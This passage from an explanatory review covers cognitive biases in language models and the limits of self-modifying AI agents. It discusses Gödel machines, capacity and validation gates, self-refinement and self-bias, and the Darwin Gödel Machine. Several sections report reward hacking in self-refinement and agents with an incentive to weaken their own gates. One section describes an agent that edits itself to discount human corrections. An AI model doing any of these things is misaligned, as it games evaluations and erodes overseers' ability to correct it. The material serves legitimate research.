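Other methods need fewer runs still. A program could show the model one option at a time, ask for a score out of 100, and pick the highest. This takes n runs, and the order of the options cannot matter because the model never sees two of them together. The model might judge less well without comparing them directly, but the theorem does not rule this method out. A program could also sort the options alphabetically before showing them to the model, which would give the same answer for every original order after a single run. The model might still favour whatever came first in the alphabet, so it could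 give the same answer every time and still be biased.

There are also problems with the theorem that order effects must exist. One of its assumptions is that a model's output depends on position as well as content, which is already close to the conclusion. The proof also relies on a claim that earlier words always receive more attention in total than later ones. Attention is the weight that a model gives to each available word, and the weights used in processing any one word add up to 1. Consider a text of three words:

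| Word being processed | Weight on word 1 | Weight on word 2 | Weight on word 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word 1 | 1 | – | – |
| Word 2 | 0.10 | 0.90 | – |
| Word 3 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Total received | 1.15 | 1.80 | 0.05 |

The second word receives more attention than the first, even though these weights satisfy the assumptions. The proof doesn't account for such cases because it omits a term when subtracting one total from the other.

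According to the anchoring theorem, an irrelevant number in the prompt (the anchor) always leaves some trace in the answer, because the model gives it some attention. But later steps in the computation could cancel the trace, and a trace need not move the answer towards the anchor. Wu and colleagues estimate that in a typical model the answer must carry at least 3.2 nats of information about the anchor (a nat is a unit of information, like a bit). A yes/no answer can carry at most 0.69 nats, so this minimum cannot hold in general.

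Their experiments are better evidence that order matters in practice. They gave 12 models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, questions with an irrelevant number in one of eight positions, and the number had more influence when it came earlier. They also found that people who saw the anchor before the background information were more strongly anchored than people who saw it afterward. They report an effect of 0.52 standard deviations, within their predicted range of 0.35 to 0.55, but the averages in the paper imply about 0.8.

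Order effects in these models seem to be errors that more computation can reduce. Running a comparison twice, once in each order, is worthwhile when choosing which of two job applicants to interview, but perhaps not when sorting a million photographs. An AI that compared each pair of photographs only once might be making the best use of limited computation, even though its preference for the first option is not itself useful.

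### Do larger models and longer reasoning help?

Knipper and colleagues found that larger models gave fewer biased answers, but that the improvement slowed beyond about 32 billion weights. The Qwen2.5 models allow a fairly clean comparison because they differ mainly in size. The table gives the share of biased answers.

| Number of weights | Availability | Anchoring | Framing | Representativeness | Average of all eight biases |
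|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 36% | 44% | 70% | 57% | 57% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 42% | 64% | 53% | 39% |
| 32 billion | 5% | 28% | 40% | 60% | 31% |
| 72 billion | 2% | 24% | 44% | 60% | 31% |

Availability bias almost disappeared, while representativeness bias did not fall at all. Representativeness bias should persist if the clues in those questions were useful, because a more capable model would keep using them. Larger models may instead have learned more stereotypes. Deciding between these explanations would require data on how often the stereotypes are right.

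Reasoning models write long chains of reasoning before they answer. Knipper and colleagues conclude that this helps with framing but not to a similar degree with other biases, though their results for individual models are more mixed. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Qwen family, gave fewer biased answers than the ordinary 32-billion-weight model on all eight biases. On representativeness, 41% of its answers were biased, compared with 60% for the ordinary model. But a reasoning version of Llama with 70 billion weights did no better on average than Llama-3.3-70B, and did worse on representativeness. The way a model learned to reason may therefore matter as much as whether it reasons at all.

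Ku and colleagues describe a case where reasoning helped a great deal. When models chose between gambles, they followed expected value almost perfectly if they reasoned step by step first. Without that reasoning, their choices were noisy and sometimes ignored the probabilities.

Lower scores on such tests do not always mean less bias. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) warn in *Large language model psychometrics* that a model may have seen the test questions during training and can then repeat the right answer while still having the bias. This risk is especially high for famous experiments, because thousands of textbooks and web pages explain the mistake. Ye and colleagues add that models are sensitive to the wording of a prompt, so a result may not hold when the same question is phrased differently. The newest models that Knipper and colleagues tested, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, date from spring 2025,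 and neither their study nor *CogBias* shows how biased the leading models of 2026 are.

Reasoning models also seem to adapt their methods to the problem. Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026), in *Are More Tokens Rational?*, gave models a puzzle in which two of several switches control a light. The model is given a set of trials and the rule that connects the two switches to the light, and has to work out which two they are. It can check one pair after another against all the trials, or go through the trials one at a time and cross out every pair that doesn't fit, which means keeping track of many pairs at once.

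The models mostly checked pairs one by one when there were few switches, and increasingly crossed pairs out as the number of switches grew. They did so less when the light comes on only if exactly one of the two switches is on, a rule that makes crossing out less effective. For example, 16 switches make 120 pairs. If the light comes on in a trial with 8 switches on, that trial leaves 28 possible pairs if both switches have to be on, but 64 if exactly one has to be on.

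Hu and colleagues argue that the models learned to use limited computation well without being rewarded for saving it. The switch between methods is sensible, and if it saves computation, at least some of these models' shortcuts are useful heuristics. But the experiment did not measure how much computation each method would have taken on the same puzzle, so it cannot show that the models switched at the best point. The reasoning models stayed almost perfectly accurate throughout, while ordinary language models that had to answer immediately got most of the harder puzzles wrong.

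Longer reasoning may also change what kind of errors remain. In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Hägele and colleagues asked models the same questions repeatedly and divided their errors into bias and variance, the two parts of the formula for the gardener's tomato plants. They define a model's incoherence as the share of its error that comes from variance:

incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

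The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors were. Larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones in some experiments but not in others.

A model's incoherence, the share of its error that comes from variance, can rise without its answers getting worse. If reasoning cuts the model's squared bias from 4 to 1 and leaves its variance at 1, incoherence rises from 20% to 50% while total error falls from 5 to 2. If the squared bias instead stays at 4 and the variance rises from 1 to 4, incoherence rises by the same amount, but total error grows from 5 to 8. In both cases, averaging several of the model's answers would reduce the variance but not the bias.

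## Can an imperfect agent make itself worse by self-modification?

Huang and colleagues damaged Qwen's abilities when they steered it against its biases, but they could switch the steering off. An agent that modifies itself has to choose its own changes, and the flaws it is trying to remove may affect its choices. How much harm this can do depends on what the agent requires before it accepts a change.

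### Waiting for proof

The strictest requirement for self-modification is a mathematical proof that the change is worth making. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program in which one part works on the machine's problem while the other searches for a new program and a proof that switching to it now gives higher expected utility than keeping the old one. The old program would have kept searching, so the comparison also covers any better changes it might have found later. The utility accounts for computation time, so a shortcut would survive if the benefit of the time it saves outweighs the harm from its errors.

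The proof has to start from axioms about the hardware, the initial program, the rewards and the environment. To prove that double-checking its calculations is a waste, the machine would need axioms that determine how often the first calculation goes wrong and how much harm an error does. Someone might be able to write these for a program that works in a small, closed setting, but nobody can write them for an assistant that deals with customers and websites. Nor can anyone yet derive from a neural network's weights how a round of retraining will affect its work on new tasks. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point. A proof can be about probabilities, so uncertainty alone doesn't rule one out, but the necessary model and proof are hard to get for a complex learning system.

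Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The machine would therefore have to ignore some real improvements even with unlimited computing power. With limited power, it also has to ignore those it can't prove in the time and memory it has. Schmidhuber thinks this should not worry us, because humans could not do much without a proof either, but people often improve things without one. For example, the owner of a bathroom scale resets it after weighing something of known weight.

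A real Gödel machine would therefore probably keep most of its biases, both harmful and useful. Its caution also depends on its axioms being true. If an axiom wrongly states that the first calculation never fails, there is a short proof that the machine should delete the second calculation.

### Settling for evidence

Wu and colleagues replace the proof with a statistical test. The agent compares the changed version with the current one on fresh cases and switches only if there is strong enough evidence that the changed version is better. Some working systems, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, also rely on test results instead of proofs.

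An agent that tests many changes will eventually accept a useless one by chance. If each useless change has a 5% chance of passing, and the tests are independent, an agent that tries 40 of them has an 87% chance of accepting at least one. Wu and colleagues simulated a program that calculated the area under a curve and could change how finely it divided the curve. In one version, the program adopted any change that looked better on eight sampled problems. In 76.5% of the runs at one level of precision, it accepted at least one change over 40 rounds that was harmful or made no difference.

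Their solution is an error budget for the agent's whole life. If the budget is 5%, test number k gets this share of it:

chance of wrongly passing test k = 5% / (k × (k + 1))

The first test gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%. However many tests the agent runs, the shares never add up to more than 5%. But later changes need more evidence. By one of the paper's formulas, about 9,500 cases are enough to give a real improvement of five percentage points a 90% chance of passing the first test, and about 14,700 are enough for the tenth. Other kinds of test may need fewer cases, but an agent with little data will have to reject many good changes.

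The budget limits errors from bad luck, but not from badly chosen cases. If all the cases come from a month in which the first calculation was always right, the agent can conclude with high statistical confidence that double-checking is useless, and delete it.

### A perfect agent

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, consider an agent that always correctly chooses the action with the highest expected utility and can rewrite itself in almost any way at any step. They prove that being able to modify itself does not harm this agent if it foresees how a change will affect its later actions and judges the resulting future by its present goals.

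Suppose a successor would act worse than the original agent in a situation the agent might face. Under the agent's current goals, switching to that successor has a lower expected utility than staying the same, so the agent will not switch. The same reasoning applies to each later modification.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate when self-modification is harmful with an agent that plays chess through a text interface. A bug lets the agent replace its goal with one that gives every outcome the maximum score. If it judges the future by the goals it will have then, the replacement looks perfect. An agent that judges by its present goals leaves them alone, for the reason Omohundro gave for his chess robot. An agent that doesn't foresee how changing its goal would affect its later actions has no preference between possible future versions of itself, and might damage itself by accident.

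"No harm" here means no harm by the agent's own goals and beliefs. If those beliefs are wrong, even this agent can discard something useful. Everitt and colleagues give the example of exploration, in which a learning system occasionally tries an option it considers inferior, in case it is mistaken. Suppose an agent is nearly certain that slot machine A pays an average of 0.6 per play and B pays 0.5, and it has a rule that makes it play B 5% of the time. By its own estimate, the rule loses 0.005 per play, so it deletes the rule. If B really pays 0.8, the agent now earns an average of 0.2 less per play than it could, and it never finds out because it no longer plays B. A perfectly rational agent does consider what it might learn from playing B, but it has to estimate that from its current beliefs.

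### Small errors that grow

No real agent always picks the best action. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) keeps Everitt's model but lets the agent's choices be slightly worse than the best.

At each step the agent receives a utility between 0 and 1. It cares less about later steps, so that each step counts g times as much as the one before, where g is the discount factor. If g is 0.9, the most it can get from any point onwards is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Viewed from the start, the agent's whole future is worth at most e less than the best possible future. Tětek and colleagues then ask how much the agent could be losing at step t, if we give that step full weight and discount only from there. The answer is:

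worst-case loss at step t = min(e / g^(t − 1), 1 / (1 − g))

A loss of L at step t counts as only L × g^(t − 1) when viewed from the start. That product can't exceed e, so L can't exceed e / g^(t − 1). The other term, 1 / (1 − g), is everything the agent could possibly lose. For e = 0.01 and g = 0.9, the worst case grows as follows:

| Step | Worst-case loss, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 23 | 0.10 |
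| 45 | 1.03 |
| 66 | 9.42 |
| 67 | 10 |

Tětek and colleagues construct an agent that comes close to this limit. With these numbers, it acts perfectly for 66 steps, handing over to a new version of itself at each step, and from step 67 on its successors do everything wrong. Viewed from the start, this loses 10 × 0.9^66 = 0.0096, within the permitted 0.01.

An agent could lose a useful heuristic in the same way. Suppose it makes backups that it won't need until step 67, when it can't function without them. By its present values, giving up the backups loses at most 0.0096, so an agent that is careless about differences below 0.01 might drop them to save a little effort. It might also drop a safeguard against a rare event. If the safeguard matters in only one case in 1,000, but going without it in that case would destroy 9 of the 10 available units, the expected loss from removing it is 0.009,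 which is also below 0.01.

With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent's loss can grow to 100 at most, and even in the worst case it takes until step 918 to reach that. The agent need not regret this, since by its values at the start it has lost at most 0.01. The growing loss matters to people who care about step 67 as much as step 1 and made the agent discount the future only because planning far ahead takes too much computation.

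### Errors that stay the same size

Now suppose the agent optimises perfectly but has slightly wrong goals, so that its rating of each step can be off by up to 0.01. It may rate a bad option 0.01 too high and a good one 0.01 too low, and so choose something 0.02 worse. If it does this at every step, it loses:

2e / (1 − g) = 0.02 / 0.1 = 0.2

This limit is the same at every step. It starts out higher than the limit for the imperfect chooser because the 0.01 now applies to each step rather than to the whole future. The imperfect chooser's worst case overtakes it at step 30.

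Wrong beliefs can do more damage. If the agent's probabilities for its next observation are off by up to 0.01, it can lose as much as 1.65, because small prediction errors add up when it plans many steps ahead. But this limit doesn't grow from one version of the agent to the next either.

A perfect optimiser judges possible successors by its own beliefs and goals, and will not choose one that does worse by that standard. Its errors therefore do not grow, but for the same reason it has no incentive to repair them. An agent with slightly wrong goals sees no advantage in a successor with the right ones. The agent that gave a fair coin a 70% chance of heads would expect a successor that assigned heads 50% to make bad bets. It might still learn from further flips, but it has no reason to rewrite its way of learning. Impatience also persists, as it did in the agent that made its discounting consistent.

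This is a problem for the idea that self-modification leads to accurate beliefs. In this model, an agent that chooses perfectly keeps the errors in its beliefs and goals, and one that chooses imperfectly can add new errors.

These numbers are all worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that real agents would do so badly. Their model lets the agent make any change at any time, and leaves out people who might notice a fault and correct it. Developers could stop the decline early by comparing the agent with a saved copy every ten steps and restoring the copy when it did better.

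Tětek and colleagues compare self-modifying agents with agents that can't modify themselves, but they assume that the latter stay within e of the best in every situation. A fixed program could also work perfectly for 66 steps and then fail, if its designers had checked only how good its future looked from the first step. The protection comes from a fresh check at each step, whether or not the agent can rewrite itself. Tětek and colleagues' proof supports this, since the agent's loss is at most e at any step where its current version is still within e of the best.

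### When every edit improves the fit

A check's reliability depends on its data, and some edits make the data less informative. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) illustrates this with a program that learns to sort numbers between −1 and 1 into two classes. The program fits a polynomial and classifies each number by whether the polynomial is positive or negative there. It can also edit itself by raising the polynomial's degree by one, which it does whenever this increases its utility.

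Suppose a program classifies data with a polynomial whose degree it can raise, and its utility is how well it fits that data. A higher degree never fits worse, because the program can set the new coefficient to zero, and it often fits better. Now suppose the program has ten data points whose classes someone assigned by tossing a coin. A polynomial of degree 9 can match any set of ten labels, so the program can reach a perfect fit through a series of edits that each seem harmless or helpful, but it will still be right only half the time on new points.

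Learning theorists measure this flexibility, or capacity, by the largest number of points that a family of rules can label in every possible way. For polynomials of degree d, the number is d + 1. Wang and colleagues study the guarantee that some finite number of examples will very probably bring a learner close to the best rule available to it, whatever the source of the data. They prove that a self-modifying learner keeps this guarantee if and only if the set of all the rules it could ever reach by editing itself has limited capacity.

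Limiting the flexibility of each version separately is not enough. If an agent considers only one rule at a time, each version has no flexibility, but the agent might still fit any data by switching between rules.

Wang and colleagues also prove that some agents will pass every limit, but the proof assumes that the agent's utility rewards capacity itself. An agent that cared only about fit would stop at degree 9 in the example, because it could not improve on a perfect fit. But it could start growing again whenever it received more data, so its flexibility might always keep pace with the data. A coding agent could do something similar by adding templates, tools and special cases until its program passes every visible test.

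### Two gates

To prevent this, Wang and colleagues propose that an agent accept an edit only if it passes two gates. The capacity gate requires the new version to stay within a family of rules that someone has fixed in advance, with a cap on its capacity that depends on the amount of data. The validation gate uses cases that the agent did not train on, and requires that:

new measured error ≤ old measured error − (2v + τ)

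Here v is the largest likely gap between measured and true error for any rule in the family, and τ is a safety margin.

If v is 3 percentage points and τ is 2, measured error has to fall by at least 8 points, for example from 30% to 22%. In the worst case, the old version's true error is 27% and the new version's is 25%, which is still an improvement of 2 points. A higher cap makes v larger, because a more flexible family contains more rules that could do well by luck. Quadrupling the validation data roughly halves v.

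Because every accepted edit reduces the true error by at least τ, the agent can't go on making edits forever:

number of accepted edits ≤ (starting error − lowest error in the family) / τ

If the agent starts with an error of 30% and the best rule in the family has an error of 10%, it can make at most ten edits. If it uses the same validation cases throughout, it can make at most three, because its measured error could fall at most from 33% to 7% and each edit needs a fall of 8 percentage points.

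An agent following this rule would leave many small biases in place. A correction that reduces true error by one point can never pass, even if the agent could make ten such corrections. The agent could avoid this by testing several corrections as a single edit, which would also help with compensating errors like the planner's.

The guarantee assumes that the training and validation cases are independent samples from the same unchanging source. An agent whose customers or tools change would need new validation data and might need a new cap.

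### Who guards the gate?

An agent that wants better scores has a reason to weaken the gates, because raising the cap or reducing the margin would let through edits it now has to reject. A third gate could control changes to the first two, but the agent would then have a reason to weaken that one.

Wang and colleagues do not claim to have solved this problem, but they suggest making the gates unchangeable, having something outside the agent enforce them, or requiring every change to a gate to preserve the limit on capacity. Wu and colleagues also keep the evaluator, the test data and the error budget out of reach of the agent's edits. This protects a bad gate as well as a good one, so if the people who set the cap made it too low, the agent will keep that bias until they change it.

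People outside can help only if the agent still learns from them. The position paper *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026) describes an agent that learns from both task rewards and human corrections, and gradually edits itself to give the corrections less weight. Each correction has less effect than the last, but ordinary tests don't detect this because the agent still does its tasks well. An agent with too much capacity can also fail to learn from corrections. If it receives 20 corrections and can store 20 exceptions, it may obey every correction without changing how it handles anything else. Wang, Dorchen and Jin support the idea with a small artificial experiment and do not claim to have shown it in deployed systems.

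### Deleting the cap

A cap on capacity is a source of statistical bias, as it was for Gigerenzer and Brighton's degree-2 temperature curve. An agent that traced that curve's errors to their causes might correctly blame the cap for some of them. If the agent then removed the cap and judged the result by its fit to the 30 observations the agent already had, the change would look like a success, although the agent's predictions might get much worse.

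With 30,000 observations, the degree-2 limit would probably do more harm than good. The agent should raise the limit but not remove it, because a polynomial of degree 29,999 could fit all the noise in those observations too. Like the gardener's shrinking factor, the limit should be adjusted as the agent's data grow.

Today's language models are harder to protect in this way because nobody has a practical way to measure their capacity, and so to cap it. Wang and colleagues accept that large models often predict well without a cap, perhaps partly because they are biased toward simple patterns. This bias is not recorded as a number, and an agent could weaken it unintentionally by changing its training method. A capacity gate might miss such a change, so the agent would have to rely on fresh validation data to detect the damage.

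## What have self-improving AI systems done to their own biases so far?

In the simplest self-improvement loops, the same model performs the tasks and judges whether a new version is better, so a bias in its judgement affects which versions it keeps. Other loops use an outside test, such as whether a program runs correctly. Researchers have usually measured only whether performance improved, but a few experiments also show what happened to a bias.

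### Models that grade their own work

In self-refinement, a language model answers a question, criticises its answer and writes a new one, while its weights stay fixed. *Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) studied this process in six models, including GPT-4 and an early version of Google's Gemini. Each model kept a new answer only if it scored that answer higher than the previous one.

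They measured how much the models overrated their own work:

self-bias = average of (the model's score for its own text − the true score)

In one test, the models translated sentences from Yoruba into English. A perfect translation scored 0, each minor error took off 1 point and each major error took off 5, down to a minimum of −25. A graduate student graded samples from before the first round of refinement and after the tenth, using a correct translation as a reference.

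| Model | Self-bias before refinement | Self-bias after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.06 | 14.6 |
| Gemini | 9.62 | 17.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 |

The translations had not measurably improved by the student's scores. One sentence was about mice that used to have diabetes and no longer do. GPT-4 wrote that the mice had no diabetes and had developed it, and both GPT-4 and the human grader scored this −11. Two rounds later, GPT-4 had changed the wording but not fixed the mistake. The human grader again gave it −11, while GPT-4 gave itself a perfect 0.

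The translations did become more fluent and easier to understand over the rounds, according to an automatic measure. In another task, the models had to write a text that used about 30 given words. GPT-3.5 included all of them in about 2% of its first attempts and about 20% by the fifth round, although its own estimate of its success rose faster.

GPT-4's weights stayed fixed, so its way of grading cannot have changed, only the text it graded. A loop that keeps only higher-scoring versions will keep real improvements, but also versions that the model happens to overrate.

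Xu and colleagues saw a similar effect without any rewriting, when models wrote several translations and picked the one they scored highest. LLaMA2-7B, a small model from Meta, overrated its work by 8.75 points when it wrote one translation and by 20.9 when it picked its highest-scored of 32.

Even an unbiased grader would overrate the translation it scores highest. Suppose its errors average zero but have a standard deviation of 5 points, and it grades 32 equally good translations. The top scorer will be the one with the largest positive error, and its score will be about 10 points too high. Selection can therefore explain part of the growth in self-bias, but not why the models already overrated their first attempts, before any selection.

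In self-reward training, a model also starts by picking the answers it rates highest, and then trains on them. That could carry the errors into its weights. Xu and colleagues expect this training to increase self-bias further, but they did not run it.

### The same grader with a fresh view

A model may grade a text more fairly if it can't see how the text was written. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 both revise and judge 23 college application essays by real applicants. The model revised each essay five times, and three people then graded every version by the same criteria as the model.

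GPT-3.5's scores for its own revised essays rose well above the human scores, which stalled and then fell in the last round. But when another copy of GPT-3.5 with the same weights saw only one essay at a time, its scores stayed close to the human ones.

The gap was also no longer statistically significant when the author and judge saw different numbers of earlier rounds. This suggests that the bias could be repaired without changing the model, by having it grade each text without seeing the conversation that led to it. This may not always be enough, because Xu and colleagues showed their models only the latest round and self-bias still grew.

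GPT-4 inflated its scores less than GPT-3.5 did, and human ratings of its later essays also rose. For GPT-3.5, human and model scores both kept rising only on grammar and punctuation, which the model could probably judge more accurately than originality.

Xu and colleagues got better results from an outside grader, a separate program that compared each translation with a correct one. It reported the location, type and severity of each error but did not supply the right words. With this help, all three models they tested improved their translations, and the score for GPT-4's sentence about the mice rose from −11 to −1 in two rounds. GPT-4 had been able to fix the sentence all along, but its own grading had not identified the errors.

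A translator rarely has the correct translation to compare with, so this tests what accurate feedback could do rather than offering a ready-made solution. Larger model size also helped, as self-bias levelled off after about five rounds in the largest LLaMA2 model but kept growing in the two smaller ones.

### A coding agent that rewrites its own tools

Programs are easier to grade, because one can run them. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues describe a coding agent that repeatedly edits the program around its language model. Each round has four steps:

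1. The system picks an agent from an archive of earlier versions.
2. Another language model reads the record of a task that this agent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The agent makes the change to its own code.
4. The new version attempts a set of coding tasks. It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the test tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, compared with 20% for the starting agent. The run took about two weeks and cost around $22,000. The weights of the language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not change during the run, so any biases in them remained.

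The best agent's ancestors had made several changes that count as heuristics, and each can go wrong:

| Change | Benefit | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| View selected lines of a file | Saves reading the whole file | Relevant code may be elsewhere |
| Summarise older messages when the conversation gets too long | Lets the agent continue | The summary may leave out a detail that matters later |
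| Reject a solution that changes only the test files, and try again | Catches a common kind of failure | The fault may really be in the tests |

The agent also gained a command that replaces one passage in a file and lost the old command that overwrote the entire file. The command it lost was a clumsy tool rather than a bias. Some other changes made the agent do more work. It tried a task up to three times if its solution failed the check, and later versions made several attempts and had another model choose among them. An agent trying to cut waste might have deleted these steps, just as it might delete double-checking that finds nothing in an ordinary month, but this agent added them because they helped it pass tests.

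The new habits also helped when the agent ran on a different model. When Zhang and colleagues replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent solved 19.0% of the tasks and the improved agent solved 59.5%.

Those experiments measured how many tasks the agents solved, not whether they became more or less biased. Zhang and colleagues also tried the process on hallucination, a model's tendency to make things up, and some variants scored better without behaving as intended.

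### Keeping the versions that did worse

The system's archive lets it correct errors that offset each other, like the planner's low guesses and padding. It can keep a version that corrects only one error and does worse, then correct the other later. Two versions in the lineage of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents.

The chance that the system picks an agent to modify is proportional to:

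1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + number of working offspring)

The first factor favours agents that score well, and the second favours agents that the system has seldom tried to improve. An agent that solves 20% of its tasks and has no offspring gets a weight of 0.047, and one that solves 50% and has nine offspring gets 0.050, so they are almost equally likely to be chosen. When Zhang and colleagues switched the archive off, the system always modified its latest working version. One bad change then made later improvements harder, and the final agent was worse.

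The agents could not edit this rule, and that protected the system from the slot-machine player's mistake of being so sure of machine A that it stopped trying machine B.

### One failure or a pattern?

The Darwin Gödel Machine bases each change on a single failed task, which isn't enough to tell whether an error is systematic. In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore let an agent compare its records on two tasks, or its record and another agent's on the same task, before it changes itself.

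Suppose an agent fails a task that depends on five parts of its program. The fault could be in any of the five. The agent then fails another task that also depends on five parts, only two of which are the same. If one fault caused both failures, it must be in one of those two shared parts, and the agent is much more likely to change the right one. If the failures had different causes, the comparison will point to the wrong parts. Liu and colleagues' mathematical argument assumes that the comparisons are sound.

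With this method, an agent built on a fairly small Qwen model went from solving 50.8% to 93.3% of the tasks in Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages. The weights again stayed fixed. The comparison is aimed at recurring faults, but the measure of success was still the number of tasks solved, which an agent can increase either by removing a bias or by working around it.

### Systems that look for shortcuts

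Some systems are used to search for heuristics. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses language models to propose changes to a program, scores the results automatically and builds on the best ones. It found a simple rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. Such a rule can be worth having even if a slower calculation would find a better assignment, because jobs have to be assigned quickly.

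Yang and colleagues describe an example from the collection of training data. Most web crawlers download far more pages than developers use. In one project, a crawler predicted which pages would be most useful for training a language model and downloaded those first. A model trained on the results reached over 95% of the performance possible with ideal selection, after the crawler had visited only 21% of the pages. The crawler saves work because it is biased towards certain kinds of page.

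A self-modifying agent can usually draft more changes than it can test, and even a weak shortcut can help it choose among them. Darzi, Balija and He (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, gave such a system a formula for guessing which of eight drafts to try, based on the success rate of the agent that wrote the draft and a rough numerical summary of the draft. The guesses were poor, with a rank correlation of only 0.18 to 0.34 with the measured results. Still, on one set of programming problems, the final agent built on GPT-4o solved 87.0% of the problems reserved for the last test, compared with 84.2% when the system considered only the earlier success rate. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gain on the same problems was 1.3 percentage points, which could easily have been chance.

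### Changing the evaluator as well

Yang and colleagues argue that a self-improving model will need to evaluate itself continuously, because fixed benchmarks go out of date and people can't grade everything. A fixed test stops being useful once a system passes all of it, and many tasks, such as writing a scientific paper, have no automatic test. But if self-bias affects the model's evaluation of itself, the model may count a change in its own preferences as progress.

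*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) lets the evaluator improve along with the agent but ties it to outside evidence. The system works in stages, and within each stage a fixed evaluator grades every agent. Meanwhile, rival evaluators compete on cases with known answers, such as papers that are known to have been accepted or rejected. At the end of the stage, a rival replaces the current evaluator if it did better on those cases. The system then deletes the old evaluator's grades so that it doesn't mix them with the new one's.

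The system ranks the rivals by a deliberately pessimistic estimate:

rating = 5th percentile of Beta(1 + right answers, 1 + wrong answers)

The Beta distribution describes which accuracies are plausible given the results so far, and the rating is set low enough that the true accuracy is probably higher. An evaluator that got 8 of 10 cases right is rated about 0.53, and one that got 80 of 100 right is rated about 0.73. The rating is a biased estimate of accuracy because it is nearly always too low. But it makes the system less likely to choose an evaluator that was just lucky on a few cases, which is the same mistake that makes a grader overrate its favourite translation. Removing this bias would probably make the system's choices worse.

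The comparison can still go wrong. If each evaluator's estimated accuracy may be off by 3 percentage points, a rival that looks slightly better could be up to 6 points worse. The two-gate rule would reject such a narrow win because it requires an improvement larger than the possible error.

For coding, the evolving evaluator was an AI reviewer that graded solutions alongside the usual tests. The best agent running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 82.1% of the reserved tasks, compared with 75.0% for a similar system that used only the tests. As with the other coding agents, these scores measure performance, not bias.

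### A reviewer that favoured AI papers

The paper-writing experiment did measure a bias in favor of AI-written papers. One AI system wrote scientific papers and another reviewed them, both built on GPT-5.5. A reviewer from the comparison system accepted between 64% and 86% of the papers by three AI writers, which was 1.42 to 1.91 times its acceptance rate for human papers.

Iacob and colleagues added a step to correct this. Whenever a new reviewer took over, the system collected the AI-written papers the old one had accepted and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. It eventually selected a reviewer that accepted AI-written and human-written papers at similar rates, around 30%.

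This is the clearest case so far of a self-improving system reducing a bias in its own evaluator, but the new reviewer was less accurate than the lenient one. It agreed with the recorded decisions on 80% of the human papers and accepted 32% of them, when it should have accepted 50%. Out of every 100 papers, it therefore accepted about 31 of the 50 good ones and 1 of the 50 bad ones, and rejected about 19 good papers. That might be a sensible bias, like the smoke alarm's, for someone with very little time to read, but it is an error for a young researcher whose good paper is rejected.

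It is also unclear how much of the original preference for AI papers was a mistake, because Iacob and colleagues showed none of those papers to human reviewers. The preference may have been partly justified if the AI papers were better than the human ones, but if they were worse, even equal acceptance rates are too generous. The added step treated every accepted AI paper as an error, which will push a reviewer towards rejection regardless of the papers' quality.

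In a related experiment, such a preference may have survived the checks. The system also evolved a writer of mathematical proofs together with a grader, and tied the grader to human marks. Three graders, including this one, gave the proofs an average of 4.33 out of 7, compared with 4.07 for an existing proof-writing program. Without the system's own grader, the averages were 4.03 for the evolved writer and 4.08 for the existing program. The evolved writer may have learned to produce proofs that its own grader scores highly, or that grader may have detected merits that the other two did not. The differences are also small enough to be due to chance.

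### AI researchers working on other models

A model can also retrain another model. Anthropic, which makes Claude, supported an August 2026 study of this, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. In it, AI agents tried to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They proposed training methods and data, tested the results on benchmarks and tried again.

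The main measure was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved, which Anthropic calls the safety headroom closed:

headroom closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that, for deception, Claude closed 85% of the gap between a model's starting score and a perfect score, while human researchers closed 20%. A model that started at 60 out of 100 would reach 94 with Claude's method and 68 with the human one. The comparison was uneven, because the 28 human researchers each had one attempt and at most eight hours to devise a method, while Claude could learn from repeated tests.

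The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not used, in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These results make it less likely that the agents had only found tricks for passing particular tests.

The study checked for side effects by testing general capability. The paper says capability was "largely" preserved, while Anthropic's summary says the fixes did not degrade it. Such a test could still miss the loss of a useful heuristic. Agreeing with the user is often sensible, since people usually know more than a model does about their own work and health. Training against sycophancy might teach a model to resist users who are wrong, but it might also make the model slower to accept corrections from users who are right. Finding out would require a test that includes conversations in which the user is right.

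In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) built an agent that retrains models to reduce political bias, sycophancy and vulnerability to certain attempts to trick them into breaking their rules. Its retraining did better on tests of these faults than simpler methods that did not adapt to their results.

People chose the faults in both projects and the target for the paper reviewer, and in the August study they also supplied the benchmarks. The agents then looked for a way to reach a target, which is different from examining their own habits and deciding which are faults. The coding agents had more freedom to choose what to change, but they used it to solve more tasks, and they mostly added habits.

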